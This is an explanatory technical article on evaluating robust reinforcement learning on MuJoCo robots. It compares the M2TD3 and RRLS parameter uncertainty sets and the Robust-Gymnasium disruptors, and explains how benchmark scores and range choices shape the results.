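# Evaluating robust reinforcement learning on MuJoCo: choosing parameter uncertainty sets and reading benchmark results

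## Robust reinforcement learning and the MuJoCo tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In robotics, most of the trials take place in a simulator, because real robots are slow, expensive to maintain and easy to break. No simulator matches its robot exactly. A part may be heavier than its simulated version, its replacement may have a different weight, and joints wear with age. A controller that works well in simulation can therefore perform badly on the real robot. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce controllers that work across a range of such differences, and researchers usually judge them by their worst result within that range.

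Many tests of robust reinforcement learning use a handful of simple robots simulated in MuJoCo (multi-joint dynamics with contact), a physics simulator. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) built 19 test tasks from six of these robots by varying one to three of each robot's physical constants. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) turned those tasks into a public benchmark, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, in *RRLS*, arguing that the field had no standard one.

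### Policies, returns and the robust objective

The usual mathematical description of a control task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Hopper, for example, is a simulated one-legged robot. Its state is 11 numbers, the positions and velocities of its parts, and an action is three torques, one per joint. MuJoCo supplies the transition rule by computing the robot's state 0.008 seconds later. The reward depends mainly on how far forward the robot moved in that time.

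A policy is a rule that turns states into actions, here a small neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards that a policy collects in one episode, which lasts at most 1,000 steps in these tasks. The raw scores in benchmark tables are these undiscounted sums. Training algorithms use the discounted return, in which a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*. Zouitine and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

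Now let ω stand for the physical constants in question, say the mass of the torso and the friction of the ground. Let Ω be the uncertainty set, which contains all the values of ω that the policy should withstand, and let J(π, ω) be the average return of policy π when the simulator runs with constants ω. The robust objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\omega\in\Omega}\ J(\pi,\omega)$$

The inner minimization finds the constants in the set at which a given policy's return is lowest. The outer maximization then picks the policy for which that lowest return is highest. The same policy must be used for every ω, so the objective doesn't allow one controller for heavy torsos and another for light ones.

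This objective is appealing because it offers a kind of guarantee. Tanabe and colleagues assume that the real robot behaves like the simulator at some unknown point in Ω, and that this point stays fixed during an episode. One of their examples is a common controller for mass-produced robot arms, which differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. If the assumption holds, the minimum expected return over Ω is a lower bound on the expected return of every arm. The guarantee no longer applies if an arm's true constants lie outside Ω, or if the arm differs from the simulator in some way that ω does not describe, so much depends on how the researcher chooses Ω.

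Domain randomisation (DR) pursues a different objective. It trains on constants drawn at random from the set and so maximises the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim U(\Omega)}\big[J(\pi,\omega)\big]$$

Here U(Ω) means that every value in the set is equally likely, so a policy can do very well by this measure and still fail in a small part of the set. For example, Tanabe and colleagues varied the masses of the pole and the cart in a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 1,000. DR averaged 918 over the values tested but scored only 57 at the worst of them. Their own worst-case method, M2TD3, averaged 613 and scored 356 at its worst, about six times DR's minimum.

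Optimizing for the worst case does not guarantee a high worst-case score. With neural networks, the estimated return can have many local minima across Ω, and Tanabe and colleagues note that such max-min problems are generally considered intractable. On six of their 19 tasks, DR ended with a higher worst-case score than M2TD3, although in three of the six the gap was smaller than M2TD3's standard error.

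The same max-min form also covers uncertainty in the observed state, the action, the reward or the transition rule (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*). For an arbitrary set of transition rules the problem is NP-hard, so much of the theory assumes a rectangular set, in which an adversary can choose the worst transition separately for each state and action. A range of torso masses is not rectangular, because the same mass applies to every transition.

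### The six robots

All six tasks belong to *Gymnasium* (2024), the Farama Foundation's open-source library of reinforcement learning environments. Each MuJoCo task adds a little random noise to the starting state, so the same policy's return varies somewhat between episodes.

Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant have to move forward. Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with one leg, and Walker has two legs. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with one front and one back leg, and Ant is a three-dimensional body with four legs. HumanoidStandup is a human-like figure that starts lying on the ground and has to get up and stay up. In InvertedPendulum, a pole is hinged on a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left and right to keep the pole from toppling.

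In the table below, "speed" is forward speed in metres per second (negative when the robot moves backwards) and "effort" is the sum of the squared control signals.

| Task | Control signals | Reward per step | Episode ends early when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 8 | 1 + speed − 0.5 × effort − contact penalty | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | speed − 0.1 × effort | never |
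| Hopper | 3 | 1 + speed − 0.001 × effort | torso drops below 0.7 m or tilts more than 0.2 radians |
| HumanoidStandup | 17 | 1 + scaled torso height − 0.1 × effort − impact penalty | never |
| InvertedPendulum | 1 | 1 | pole leans more than 0.2 radians |
| Walker | 6 | 1 + speed − 0.001 × effort | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m or torso tilts more than 1 radian |

The rules for ending an episode shape the scores as much as the rewards do. Under the rules in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 1,000, all from the bonus for staying upright. M2TD3's worst-case score on the Hopper task with three varying constants is 284, so at its worst constants the robot most likely falls within the first few hundred steps rather than just hopping slowly. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page describes the same kind of bonus and ending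 rule, but the robot can lean much further before the episode ends.

InvertedPendulum's score is the easiest to interpret. Under the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* rules, the return is the number of steps the pole stayed up, so DR's worst-case score of 57 means that the pole fell after about 57 steps on average. Ant's score is harder to interpret. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, the episode continues as long as the torso stays within its height limits, and each step earns a bonus of 1 point but loses 4 points if all eight control signals are at full strength. An Ant can therefore survive to the end and still finish with a negative return.

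In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* task, falling doesn't end the episode. A robot that lands on its back stays there and keeps incurring the effort penalty until time runs out. Applying all six torques at full strength while staying in place loses 0.6 points per step, or 600 over an episode. Tanabe and colleagues trained an ordinary policy at the nominal parameters (the values in the unmodified MuJoCo model) and tested it on the three HalfCheetah sets, where its worst-case scores were between −340 and −610. A robot thrashing in place would score about the same, but running backwards would also lose points, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

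The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* task also runs for the full 1,000 steps. Its rewards are very large because they depend on the absolute height of the torso divided by the short time between actions. The same ordinary policy had an average return of about 103,000 over the range of torso masses in this task, compared with about 2,400 over the range of friction values in Hopper. An average of raw returns across robots would therefore mostly reflect the Humanoid Standup result.

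In Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, the policy receives only positions and velocities, so it has no direct information about the masses or the friction. The HumanoidStandup observation also contains 130 numbers that describe the mass and inertia of the body parts. A policy there can in principle read the masses that the test varies, which makes robustness on this task a different and perhaps easier problem.

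The table gives the rewards and limits for version 5 of the tasks. Zouitine and colleagues list 27 observed numbers for Ant and 376 for HumanoidStandup, where version 5 has 105 and 348, so their suite evidently follows an earlier version. The physics also differs between versions. Up to version 4, Walker's left foot had friction 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, but in version 5 both have 1.9. Ant's contact penalty was optional in version 4 and off by default.

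### Five training methods

TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) is the non-robust method that the others build on. As Tanabe and colleagues describe it, TD3 trains a critic and an actor together. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates more highly. TD3 keeps two critics and learns from the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimating returns. Robustness benchmarks use it as the baseline and train it only at the nominal parameters. On InvertedPendulum, it scored the maximum of 1,000 at the nominal pole mass, averaged 734 over the range of pole masses tested, and scored 24 at the worst pole mass.

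In these benchmarks, DR is TD3 except that the simulator draws new constants from the uncertainty set at the start of each episode. The actor and critic learn from a mixture of lighter and heavier, more and less slippery versions of the robot, without receiving the drawn values.

M2TD3 (Max-Min TD3) is Tanabe and colleagues' own method. Its critic takes the physical constants as an input along with the state and the action, so it can estimate how the same action would turn out with a light torso and with a heavy one. The actor does not receive the constants, so the finished policy runs without them. During training, the algorithm keeps five points in Ω as candidate worst cases. At each actor update, the critic estimates the current policy's return at all five. The algorithm then improves the policy at the point with the lowest estimate and moves that point to lower the estimated return further,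 leaving the other four where they are. Training episodes use random constants for the first 100,000 steps and mostly constants near the candidates after that.

The algorithm keeps several candidates because a single one can get stuck, which leaves the policy robust near that point and poor elsewhere. For the same reason, it randomly redraws any candidate that comes too close to another or has rarely been the worst of the five. On InvertedPendulum with a varying pole mass, the worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. Scores rose with more candidates, as expected, but the standard errors are around 100, so the exact benefit of each extra candidate is uncertain.

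RARL (Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second policy, the adversary, to minimize the robot's reward. Zouitine and colleagues describe the adversary as applying an external force at every time step; in Hopper, it pushes the foot. Tanabe and colleagues' main comparison uses an adapted version of RARL in which the adversary chooses values of the physical constants instead of forces. This version runs on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, whereas DR and M2TD3 have the advantage of running on TD3. To remove this difference, Tanabe and colleagues also ran their own method, M2TD3, on DDPG, and it still beat RARL in most tasks.

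Tanabe and colleagues attribute RARL's weakness to training one player while the other is held fixed, then switching. They illustrate the problem with the function y² − x² + αxy, where one player chooses x to maximize it and the other chooses y to minimize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. But if the players take turns responding optimally, x becomes αy/2 and then y becomes −αx/2, so each round multiplies y by −α²/4. With α = 3 that factor is −2.25, and both x and y swing further from zero each round. Stopping each turn early reduces the effect, but they argue that it doesn't eliminate the problem, because RARL's critic doesn't take the adversary's action as an input and so the task it is trained on keeps changing.

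NR-MDP (noisy action robust MDP), introduced by Tessler and colleagues in 2019, trains a policy under disturbed actions, with the simulator's physics unchanged. The simulator executes a blend of the policy's action *a* and an adversary's action *b*, α*a* + (1 − α)*b*, with α between 0 and 1. For example, if α is 0.9 and the policy chooses a torque of +1 while the adversary chooses −1, the joint gets +0.8. Xu and colleagues list noisy actuators, limited power and complete actuator failure as real-world counterparts. Because training doesn't vary mass or friction, a test on changed masses measures how far robustness to disturbed actions carries over to changed physics. It did not carry over in Zouitine and colleagues' tests, where NR-MDP's mean worst-case score was below that of plain TD3 on all five robots.

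### The parts of a robustness test

Between a trained policy and a published robustness score there are six steps, and each involves a choice:

1. The researcher fixes the uncertainty set: which constants vary, and between what limits. The largest sets in the two anchor works vary three constants at once.
2. Code writes the new values into the MuJoCo model. A mass or a friction coefficient is one entry among many there, and whether related entries change along with it depends on the code.
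3. The test needs a rule for timing. Under static uncertainty the constants are unknown but stay fixed for a whole episode; under dynamic uncertainty they may change at every time step.
4. Nobody can test every value in a continuous range, so the researcher picks an evaluation grid of evenly spaced values. Tanabe and colleagues used ten per constant, which makes 1,000 combinations for three constants, and ran 30 episodes at each. The lowest of the resulting averages is the worst-case score, and their mean is the average score.
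5. Because raw returns differ so much between robots, many comparisons normalise them. Zouitine and colleagues rescale each robot's scores so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.
6. Last comes the comparison between methods. Each method needs several training runs from different seeds (random starting points), since runs that differ only in seed can end with very different policies. Both groups used ten runs per method.

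## The uncertainty sets in the benchmark suites

Early papers on robust reinforcement learning mostly defined their own uncertainty sets. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) mention three papers that tested on five, eight and nine tasks respectively, each with a single kind of disturbance. Readers had little chance of telling whether a good score in such a test came from the method or from a convenient choice of range.

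### Early tests

EPOpt, a training method that Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2017, drew each simulated robot's mass, ground friction, joint damping and armature (extra inertia at a joint that represents its motor) from Gaussian distributions, so moderate robots were far more common than extreme ones. Mankowitz and colleagues (2019) instead chose three perturbations per task, and their method, R-MPO, trained against the worst of them. Tanabe and colleagues point out that a drawback of this design is that the worst-case performance depends on which scenarios the researcher chooses.

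Another option is to express every change as a multiple of the default value. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021) scales the body masses by a constant in one test and the friction in another, then plots the return against that constant. The unmodified robot is at 1 on the axis, so it's easy to see how far each test departs from it.

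Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limited the change in the robot's motion and left the constants themselves without fixed ranges. Their adversary adjusts a vector φ of simulator constants, which can be long. In its simplest form, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\,W\big(P_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here P₀ is the nominal transition rule, P_φ is the rule with the changed constants, and the average runs over states and actions. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. With ε = 0.01, the changed simulator could be off by 0.01 all the time, or off by 1 in one case out of a hundred. Abdullah and colleagues argue that this matches what engineers expect of a decent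 simulator, which may have a small constant bias and occasional large errors, but not frequent large ones.

A set of this kind is always centred on the nominal robot. How far each constant can vary depends on its effect on the motion, so a leg mass with little effect can vary a lot, while a sensitive friction value can't. The drawback is that a reader can't tell directly from ε how heavy a torso may get. Values of ε from two laboratories are also comparable only if both average over the same states.

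Abdullah and colleagues first used a neural network to represent the changed physics. On a pole-balancing task, the network produced "worst cases" in which the angle changed without any change in angular velocity. Restricting the adversary to changing the simulator's own constants removed these impossible motions, and the later benchmark suites have the same advantage. They also criticized researchers for rarely comparing new robust methods with other robust methods. Most researchers showed only that their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning, which isn't trained for robustness.

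### The M2TD3 ranges

Tanabe and colleagues defined their sets directly in terms of the constants. Each set is a box that gives every constant an interval and contains all combinations of values from those intervals. The number in a set's name is the number of constants that vary, so Ant 1 varies the torso mass and Ant 3 varies the torso mass and two leg masses. RRLS includes 17 of the 19 sets and omits two smaller variants.

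The table gives the M2TD3 ranges and their nominal values. The last column shows the percentage of each interval that lies below the nominal value, which would be 50% if the interval were centred on it.

| Robot | Constant | Sets | Range | Nominal | Multiple of nominal | Share below nominal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | torso mass | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.33 | 0.30–9.1 | 8% |
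| Ant | front left leg mass | 2, 3 | 0.01–3.0 | 0.04 | 0.25–75 | 1% |
| Ant | front right leg mass | 3 | 0.01–3.0 | 0.06 | 0.17–50 | 2% |
| HalfCheetah | friction | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.4 | 0.25–10 | 8% |
| HalfCheetah | torso mass | 2, 3 | 0.1–7.0 | 6.36 | 0.016–1.1 | 91% |
| HalfCheetah | back thigh mass | 3 | 0.1–3.0 | 1.53 | 0.065–2.0 | 49% |
| Hopper | friction | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1–3.0 | 1.00 | 0.10–3.0 | 31% |
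| Hopper | torso mass | 2, 3 | 0.1–3.0 | 3.53 | 0.028–0.85 | 100% |
| Hopper | thigh mass | 3 | 0.1–4.0 | 3.93 | 0.025–1.02 | 98% |
| HumanoidStandup | torso mass | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1–16.0 | 8.32 | 0.012–1.9 | 52% |
| HumanoidStandup | right foot mass | 2 | 0.1–8.0 | 1.77 | 0.056–4.5 | 21% |
| HumanoidStandup | right foot mass | 3 | 0.1–5.0 | 1.77 | 0.056–2.8 | 34% |
| HumanoidStandup | left thigh mass | 3 | 0.1–8.0 | 4.53 | 0.022–1.8 | 56% |
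| InvertedPendulum | pole mass | 1, 2 | 1.0–31.0 | 4.90 | 0.20–6.3 | 13% |
| InvertedPendulum | cart mass | 2 | 1.0–11.0 | 9.42 | 0.11–1.2 | 84% |
| Walker | friction | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.7 | 0.14–5.7 | 15% |
| Walker | torso mass | 2, 3 | 0.1–5.0 | 3.53 | 0.028–1.4 | 70% |
| Walker | thigh mass | 3 | 0.1–6.0 | 3.93 | 0.025–1.5 | 65% |

The ranges vary widely when expressed as multiples of the nominal values. An Ant's front left leg can have up to about 75 times its nominal mass (the true ratio is between about 67 and 86, because the nominal mass of 0.04 is rounded). A HalfCheetah's torso can have as little as 1/64 of its nominal mass but can be at most 10% heavier than nominal. The ranges in 14 of the 18 rows start at exactly 0.1, for parts with nominal masses as different as 0.33 and 8.32. Tanabe and colleagues seem to have picked round numbers in the simulator's units rather than multiples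 of the nominal values.

As a result, "robust" means something different for each robot. DR draws uniformly from the box, so in about 90% of Ant 3 episodes the torso and both front legs are heavier than nominal. The front left leg in those episodes averages 38 times its nominal mass. On Hopper 3 the torso is always lighter than nominal, and the torso and thigh average roughly half their nominal mass. A high score is therefore mostly evidence of how a policy handles heavier bodies on Ant 3 and lighter ones on Hopper 3. Only three rows, two for HumanoidStandup and one for HalfCheetah, come close to testing increases and decreases equally.

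When an interval extends further on one side of the nominal value, a method can still do badly on the shorter side. On InvertedPendulum 1, DR did well over most of the range but badly at small pole masses. Pole masses below the nominal value make up only 13% of the interval, so DR trained on them in about one episode in eight. That may partly explain the failure, though a very light pole could also be hard to balance. Tanabe and colleagues didn't test an interval with a different split around the nominal value, so their results can't separate these two explanations.

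Combining the intervals into a box produces some strange robots. The nominal Ant torso is about eight times as heavy as the front left leg, but in one corner of Ant 3, each front leg is 30 times as heavy as the torso. In one corner of HalfCheetah 3, the back thigh is 30 times as heavy as the torso, although the nominal torso is about four times as heavy as the thigh. InvertedPendulum 2 includes a pole 31 times as heavy as its cart. Manufacturing errors and worn joints won't produce machines like these, but a single corner can determine the worst-case score, which is the minimum over the entire box.

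The scale of the ranges also affects how well M2TD3 can search them. The algorithm keeps five candidate worst cases and redraws any that comes within 0.1 of another, measured by summing the differences across all the constants. If the code applies that threshold to the raw values, two Ants that differ only in the mass of the front left leg, 0.01 in one and 0.11 in the other, count as duplicates, even though the first leg has a quarter of its nominal mass and the second almost three times. On InvertedPendulum 1, where the interval is 30 units long, the same threshold is negligible. The RRLS experiments rescale each interval to run from 0 to 1, which puts the constants on the same scale. Rescaling doesn't move the nominal values towards the middle of their intervals, though. The nominal mass of the Ant's front left leg becomes 0.01, and that of the Hopper's torso becomes 1.18, which is outside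 the interval.

The nominal values are specific to one version of the simulator. The original code, akimotolab's *M2TD3 and SoftM2TD3*, runs on the old MuJoCo release mjpro150 and a modified copy of Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, whereas RRLS runs on Gymnasium. The robot models have changed between versions, so calculating exact multiples requires the nominal values from the version in use. The table, for instance, lists different nominal masses for the Ant's two front legs (0.04 and 0.06), although the robot is symmetric. The two labels may well refer to different segments of the leg.

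### Three oddities in the sets

The Hopper 2 and Hopper 3 sets exclude the robot's nominal torso mass of 3.53, because their range for it stops at 3.0. Tanabe and colleagues note in their appendix that these are the only two sets without the original values, but they don't explain why. The Walker's torso has the same nominal mass, and its range goes up to 5.0.

This has a small theoretical consequence. If the nominal constants ω₀ are in the set, then for any policy π

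$$\min_{\omega\in\Omega}J(\pi,\omega)\ \le\ J(\pi,\omega_0)\ \le\ \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\omega_0)$$

so no worst-case score can exceed the best possible return on the unmodified robot. On Hopper 2 and 3 that ceiling no longer applies, since a lighter Hopper might in principle outrun the normal one. So far this hasn't mattered in practice. The best worst-case score that Tanabe and colleagues report on Hopper 2 is 579, and an ordinary TD3 policy earns about 3,010 on the unmodified Hopper.

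Hopper 3 excludes the standard torso, so a policy trained on it with DR never encounters the normal Hopper in training or testing. It could have good average and worst-case scores and still fall over with a standard torso. TD3 trains only on the standard torso and is then tested only on others. RRLS uses Hopper 3 for its main results and defines TD3's score as zero, so the zero point for Hopper comes from a policy that never trained on any robot in the set.

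The second oddity is that the two anchor papers define HalfCheetah 1 differently. The M2TD3 paper varies friction from 0.1 to 4.0, while the published RRLS table gives a range of 0.1 to 3.0, or 0.25 to 7.5 times nominal. Tanabe and colleagues call this narrower range Small HalfCheetah 1. It is one of two variants they made to study the effect of a narrower interval, and the other, Small Hopper 1, varies friction from 0.1 to 2.0. The choice of range can affect the conclusion, because DR and M2TD3 have nearly equal worst-case scores on the wide HalfCheetah set and DR is clearly ahead on the small one.

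The mismatch could be a typo in the table or a real difference in the suite. SuReLI, the research team that maintains the RRLS code, lists the Ant 2 ranges in its documentation, and they match both papers. The documentation doesn't list the HalfCheetah ranges, so users should print the bounds from their installed copy before running HalfCheetah 1 and report them with the score. The published RRLS comparison isn't affected, because it uses only the sets with three constants, and the friction range in HalfCheetah 3 is the same in both papers.

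The third oddity is in HumanoidStandup, where the right foot's mass goes up to 8.0 when two constants vary but only up to 5.0 when three do. A given policy's true worst case can therefore improve when the third constant is added, because feet with masses between 5.0 and 8.0 drop out of the test. If each set contained the one before it, with the extra constant fixed at its nominal value in the smaller set, the worst case could only stay the same or get worse. The left thigh, new in the third set, has the upper limit of 8.0 that the foot had before, so the two may have been mixed up. RRLS copied both ranges unchanged.

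Hopper breaks the sequence too, and more completely. Hopper 1 varies only the friction and keeps the torso at its nominal mass of 3.53, which lies outside Hopper 2's range. The two sets therefore have no robot in common, and the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of an additional uncertain constant. Tanabe and colleagues also increased the training budget, from 2 million steps with one varying constant to 4 million with two and 5 million with three. Even on Ant, where the sets are nested, M2TD3's worst-case score rose from 3,840 on Ant 1 to 4,130 on Ant 2. An optimal policy's worst-case score can't rise when the set grows, so the increase must come from the longer training or from chance.

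### How RRLS packages the sets

RRLS provides ready-made test environments based on the ranges. Users can set each robot's varied constants by name in the code (e.g. "torsomass"), either at the start of an episode or during it, so the same robot can be used for both static and dynamic uncertainty. Wrappers (code placed between the robot and the training algorithm) set up training for DR, RARL and NR-MDP. The DR wrapper draws constants uniformly unless the user supplies another rule, and the RARL wrapper lets the adversary control either constants or forces.

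For testing, SuReLI supplies a fixed list of environments for each set, with ten values per constant as in the M2TD3 paper, so everyone who uses the list tests the same robots. The code keeps the bounds separate from the robots, so building an evaluation grid for a different range takes only a few lines. For example, a researcher could build a balanced Hopper set, with every mass between half and twice its nominal value, without changing the simulator. The scores would no longer be comparable with the published ones, which has probably helped keep the original boxes in use.

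The published RRLS comparison covers five robots, each with its three-constant set. InvertedPendulum has no such set and is missing from the results.

### The force sets

RRLS has a second family of sets, in the style of RARL, where an adversary applies forces to the robot's body and the constants stay at their nominal values. Each force lies between −3 and 3.

| Robot | Parts that the adversary pushes | Number of forces |
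| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | torso, front left leg, front right leg | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | torso, back foot, front foot | 6 |
| Hopper | foot | 2 |
| HumanoidStandup | torso, right thigh, left foot | 6 |
| InvertedPendulum | pole | 1 or 2 |
| Walker | leg, left foot | 4 |

These force sets are symmetric, unlike the parameter boxes. Zero force is at the centre, so the unmodified robot is always included and pushes in opposite directions are equally available. Like the boxes, however, they use a single absolute scale for very different bodies. If the torso is treated as a free object and the values are in newtons and kilograms, a force of 3 accelerates the Ant's torso at about 9 metres per second squared, nearly as much as gravity. The HumanoidStandup torso is 25 times as heavy, so the same force accelerates it at less than 0.4. The limbs lower both figures, but the gap between the robots remains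 large. Withstanding the Humanoid's force set may therefore be only weak evidence that a method is robust.

The published description of these sets leaves two details unclear. For InvertedPendulum, it gives a two-dimensional range but names only one force, "pole force y". The direction of the y forces is also unclear. Each of the other pushed parts has an x force and a y force, but Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah move in a vertical plane, where MuJoCo's usual axes are x for forward and z for up. A force along the y axis would push these robots sideways, but their joints don't let them move that way. The second force presumably acts vertically, but this is worth checking in the code before trusting a result on the force sets.

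Tanabe and colleagues also tested an extension of M2TD3 in which the adversary chooses external forces instead of constant parameters. M2TD3 again had better worst-case scores than DR and RARL, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the peculiar shape of the parameter boxes.

### Robust-Gymnasium's disruptors

Gu and colleagues describe RRLS as the only earlier benchmark built specifically to evaluate robustness. Their suite, Robust-Gymnasium, is meant to be much broader, with over sixty tasks from eleven families, including robot arms, dexterous hands, mazes and teams of robots. The project's overview page, Robust Gymnasium, gives the total as at least 170 tasks. Part of the difference may come from counting versions separately, since the suite offers most of its MuJoCo robots in versions 2 to 5.

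The central idea is the disruptor, a module that interferes at one point in the loop between policy and robot. An observation disruptor alters the state or reward that the policy receives, an action disruptor alters the command before it reaches the joints, and an environment disruptor alters the physics or the surroundings. The user also picks a mode, which can be random noise, a disturbance chosen by an adversary, a shift in the robot's own body, or an outside change such as wind or an obstacle. The user then sets whether the disturbance occurs at every step, once per episode, or at longer intervals.

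Only the environment disruptor corresponds to the sets in M2TD3 and RRLS, but it varies gravity, wind and the lengths of body parts rather than the mass of one body part. Gu and colleagues adapted its settings from OMPO, a training method designed for changing dynamics.

| Robot | Constant | Range of random draws | Centre of the sine wave | Multiple of reference value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
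| Ant, Humanoid | gravity | 9.81–19.82 | 14.715 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Ant, Humanoid | wind | 0.8–1.2 | 1.0 | no reference (still air is 0) |
| Walker | torso length | 0.1–0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Walker | foot length | 0.05–0.15 | 0.1 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Hopper | torso length | 0.3–0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Hopper | foot length | 0.29–0.49 | 0.39 | 0.74–1.26 |

The reference value for gravity is Earth's 9.81. The reference value for each length is the centre of its range, because Gu and colleagues describe the changed length as the original length plus a sine wave.

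The length ranges are balanced and fairly modest. Someone might build a Hopper with a torso a quarter longer or shorter, but is unlikely to build an Ant with a leg 75 times its normal weight. The gravity range is again one-sided, running from the normal value to about double. Even the suite's "deterministic" setting fixes gravity at 14.715, one and a half times normal. The wind range excludes still air, so the combined set for Ant and Humanoid, like the Hopper 2 set, doesn't include normal conditions.

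The suite uses the random draws at the start and a sine wave during training. For gravity the formula is

$$g = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i)$$

which swings between 9.81 and 19.62. The upper limit of the random draws, 19.82, is probably a slip for the same 19.62, although it also appears in the sample code; a difference of 1% hardly matters. The shape of the distribution matters more. A sine wave lingers near its turning points, so about a third of its values fall in the outermost 13% of the range, while uniform draws would land there only 13% of the time. Two researchers could both describe gravity as varying between one and two times normal and still train on noticeably different mixtures of conditions.

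It is also unclear what *i* counts. The formula calls it "i_episode", but Gu and colleagues define it as the training step number, and the surrounding text mentions adding noise "during each step". If *i* counts episodes, gravity stays constant within each episode and completes a cycle in about 13 episodes. If it counts steps, gravity completes a cycle about every 13 steps, and the task becomes one of dynamic uncertainty.

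The disruptors for observations and actions mostly add noise. In the HalfCheetah tests, the noise is Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. This is a probability distribution rather than an uncertainty set in the strict sense. A Gaussian is unbounded, so there is no worst value to guard against, and the natural score is an average. The suite also offers uniform noise, which is bounded. One of its tests uses the range from 0.2 to 0.8, so the policy faces a constant bias of 0.5 plus random variation.

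In that test, Gu and colleagues compared uniform noise with an adversary that was a large language model. At set intervals, the model receives the robot's current state and the current and previous rewards, and is prompted to return a slightly altered state. Its changes, restricted to the same 0.2–0.8 range, reduced the return of PPO (a widely used non-robust training method) more than uniform noise did. Attacking every 100 steps instead of every 500 reduced the return further. The result shows that well-chosen disturbances hurt more than random ones of similar size. It doesn't measure the worst case, because the language model may not find the most harmful state within its limits.

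For robot arms, the environment disruptor changes the scene. One task adds a second arm that gets in the first one's way. In a door-opening task, the distance to the door and the height of its handle vary together. The M2TD3 boxes can't express this link, because a box includes every combination of values. If heavier torsos in a production line tended to come with heavier legs, a set with linked values would describe the robots better and would leave out the least likely combinations.

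Robust-Gymnasium users assemble a test from a task, a disruptor, a mode and a frequency, whereas RRLS provides a fixed list of test environments with a worst-case score. Published Robust-Gymnasium results mostly measure performance in the original or deployment environment. A paper therefore needs to give more than the suite's name to identify the uncertainty set, while "RRLS, Ant 3" is enough to identify at least the ranges.

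## What changing a mass or a friction value does in MuJoCo

A MuJoCo robot is defined in an XML file that lists its body parts, their shapes and the joints between them. According to MuJoCo's *Modeling* chapter, the simulator compiles this file into a low-level table of numbers called mjModel and computes all motion from that table. To apply a torso mass of 2.0 from an uncertainty set, code must either edit the file and recompile it or overwrite the entry in the compiled table, and the two methods can produce different robots from the same value.

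### Editing the file or overwriting the table

The Walker file, which *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) reproduces from Gym, doesn't list the masses of the body parts, so the compiler calculates them from each part's shape and a density of 1,000 kg per cubic metre. Walker's torso is a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) 0.5 m long and 0.1 m thick, so its mass is 3.67 kg. Tanabe and colleagues list 3.53 kg, probably because older releases of the simulator computed the volume slightly differently.

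The compiler also computes the part's rotational inertia from the same shape, so doubling the density and recompiling doubles both the mass and the rotational inertia. Compiling a simple model takes less than a second, but a training run of 5 million steps has at least 5,000 episodes, and many more if the robot keeps falling, so the time spent recompiling for each episode adds up.

Zouitine and colleagues describe an RRLS function, set_params, that overwrites parameter values directly in the physics engine. It takes absolute values, not multiples of the nominal ones, which is easy to get wrong. For example, SuReLI's sample code sets every Ant parameter to 1, which makes the torso three times as heavy as its nominal mass and the front left leg 25 times as heavy.

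The effect also depends on which body part a parameter name refers to. In RRLS, Walker's "thigh mass" and "left thigh mass" are separate parameters, and the Walker 3 set varies only the first. This makes the robot lopsided, because one thigh can weigh anywhere from 0.1 to 6 kg while the other stays at about 4 kg. Each Ant leg has three masses (leg, auxiliary and ankle), so "front left leg mass" appears to cover just one segment of the leg.

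In the sample code on Robust Gymnasium's *Environment Disruptor* page, the code can draw new damping and friction-loss values for the joints, or new positions for the body parts, at each step of the episode and write them into the robot's XML file. It then advances the simulation without reloading the file, so the running robot keeps its old values unless another part of the suite reloads the file.

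The same code changes every joint in the file, including joints that exist only to let the torso move through space. Walker has three of these, all with zero damping. Adding damping to them would make the robot move as though through a thick fluid, which is different from giving it stiff knees.

### How MuJoCo combines two friction values

MuJoCo gives each shape three friction coefficients. The sliding coefficient determines how much sideways force a contact can withstand. With a coefficient of 0.5, a foot slips once the sideways force exceeds half the force pressing it down. The torsional coefficient determines how strongly the contact resists spinning on the spot, like a heel turning on the floor, and the rolling coefficient determines how strongly it resists rolling.

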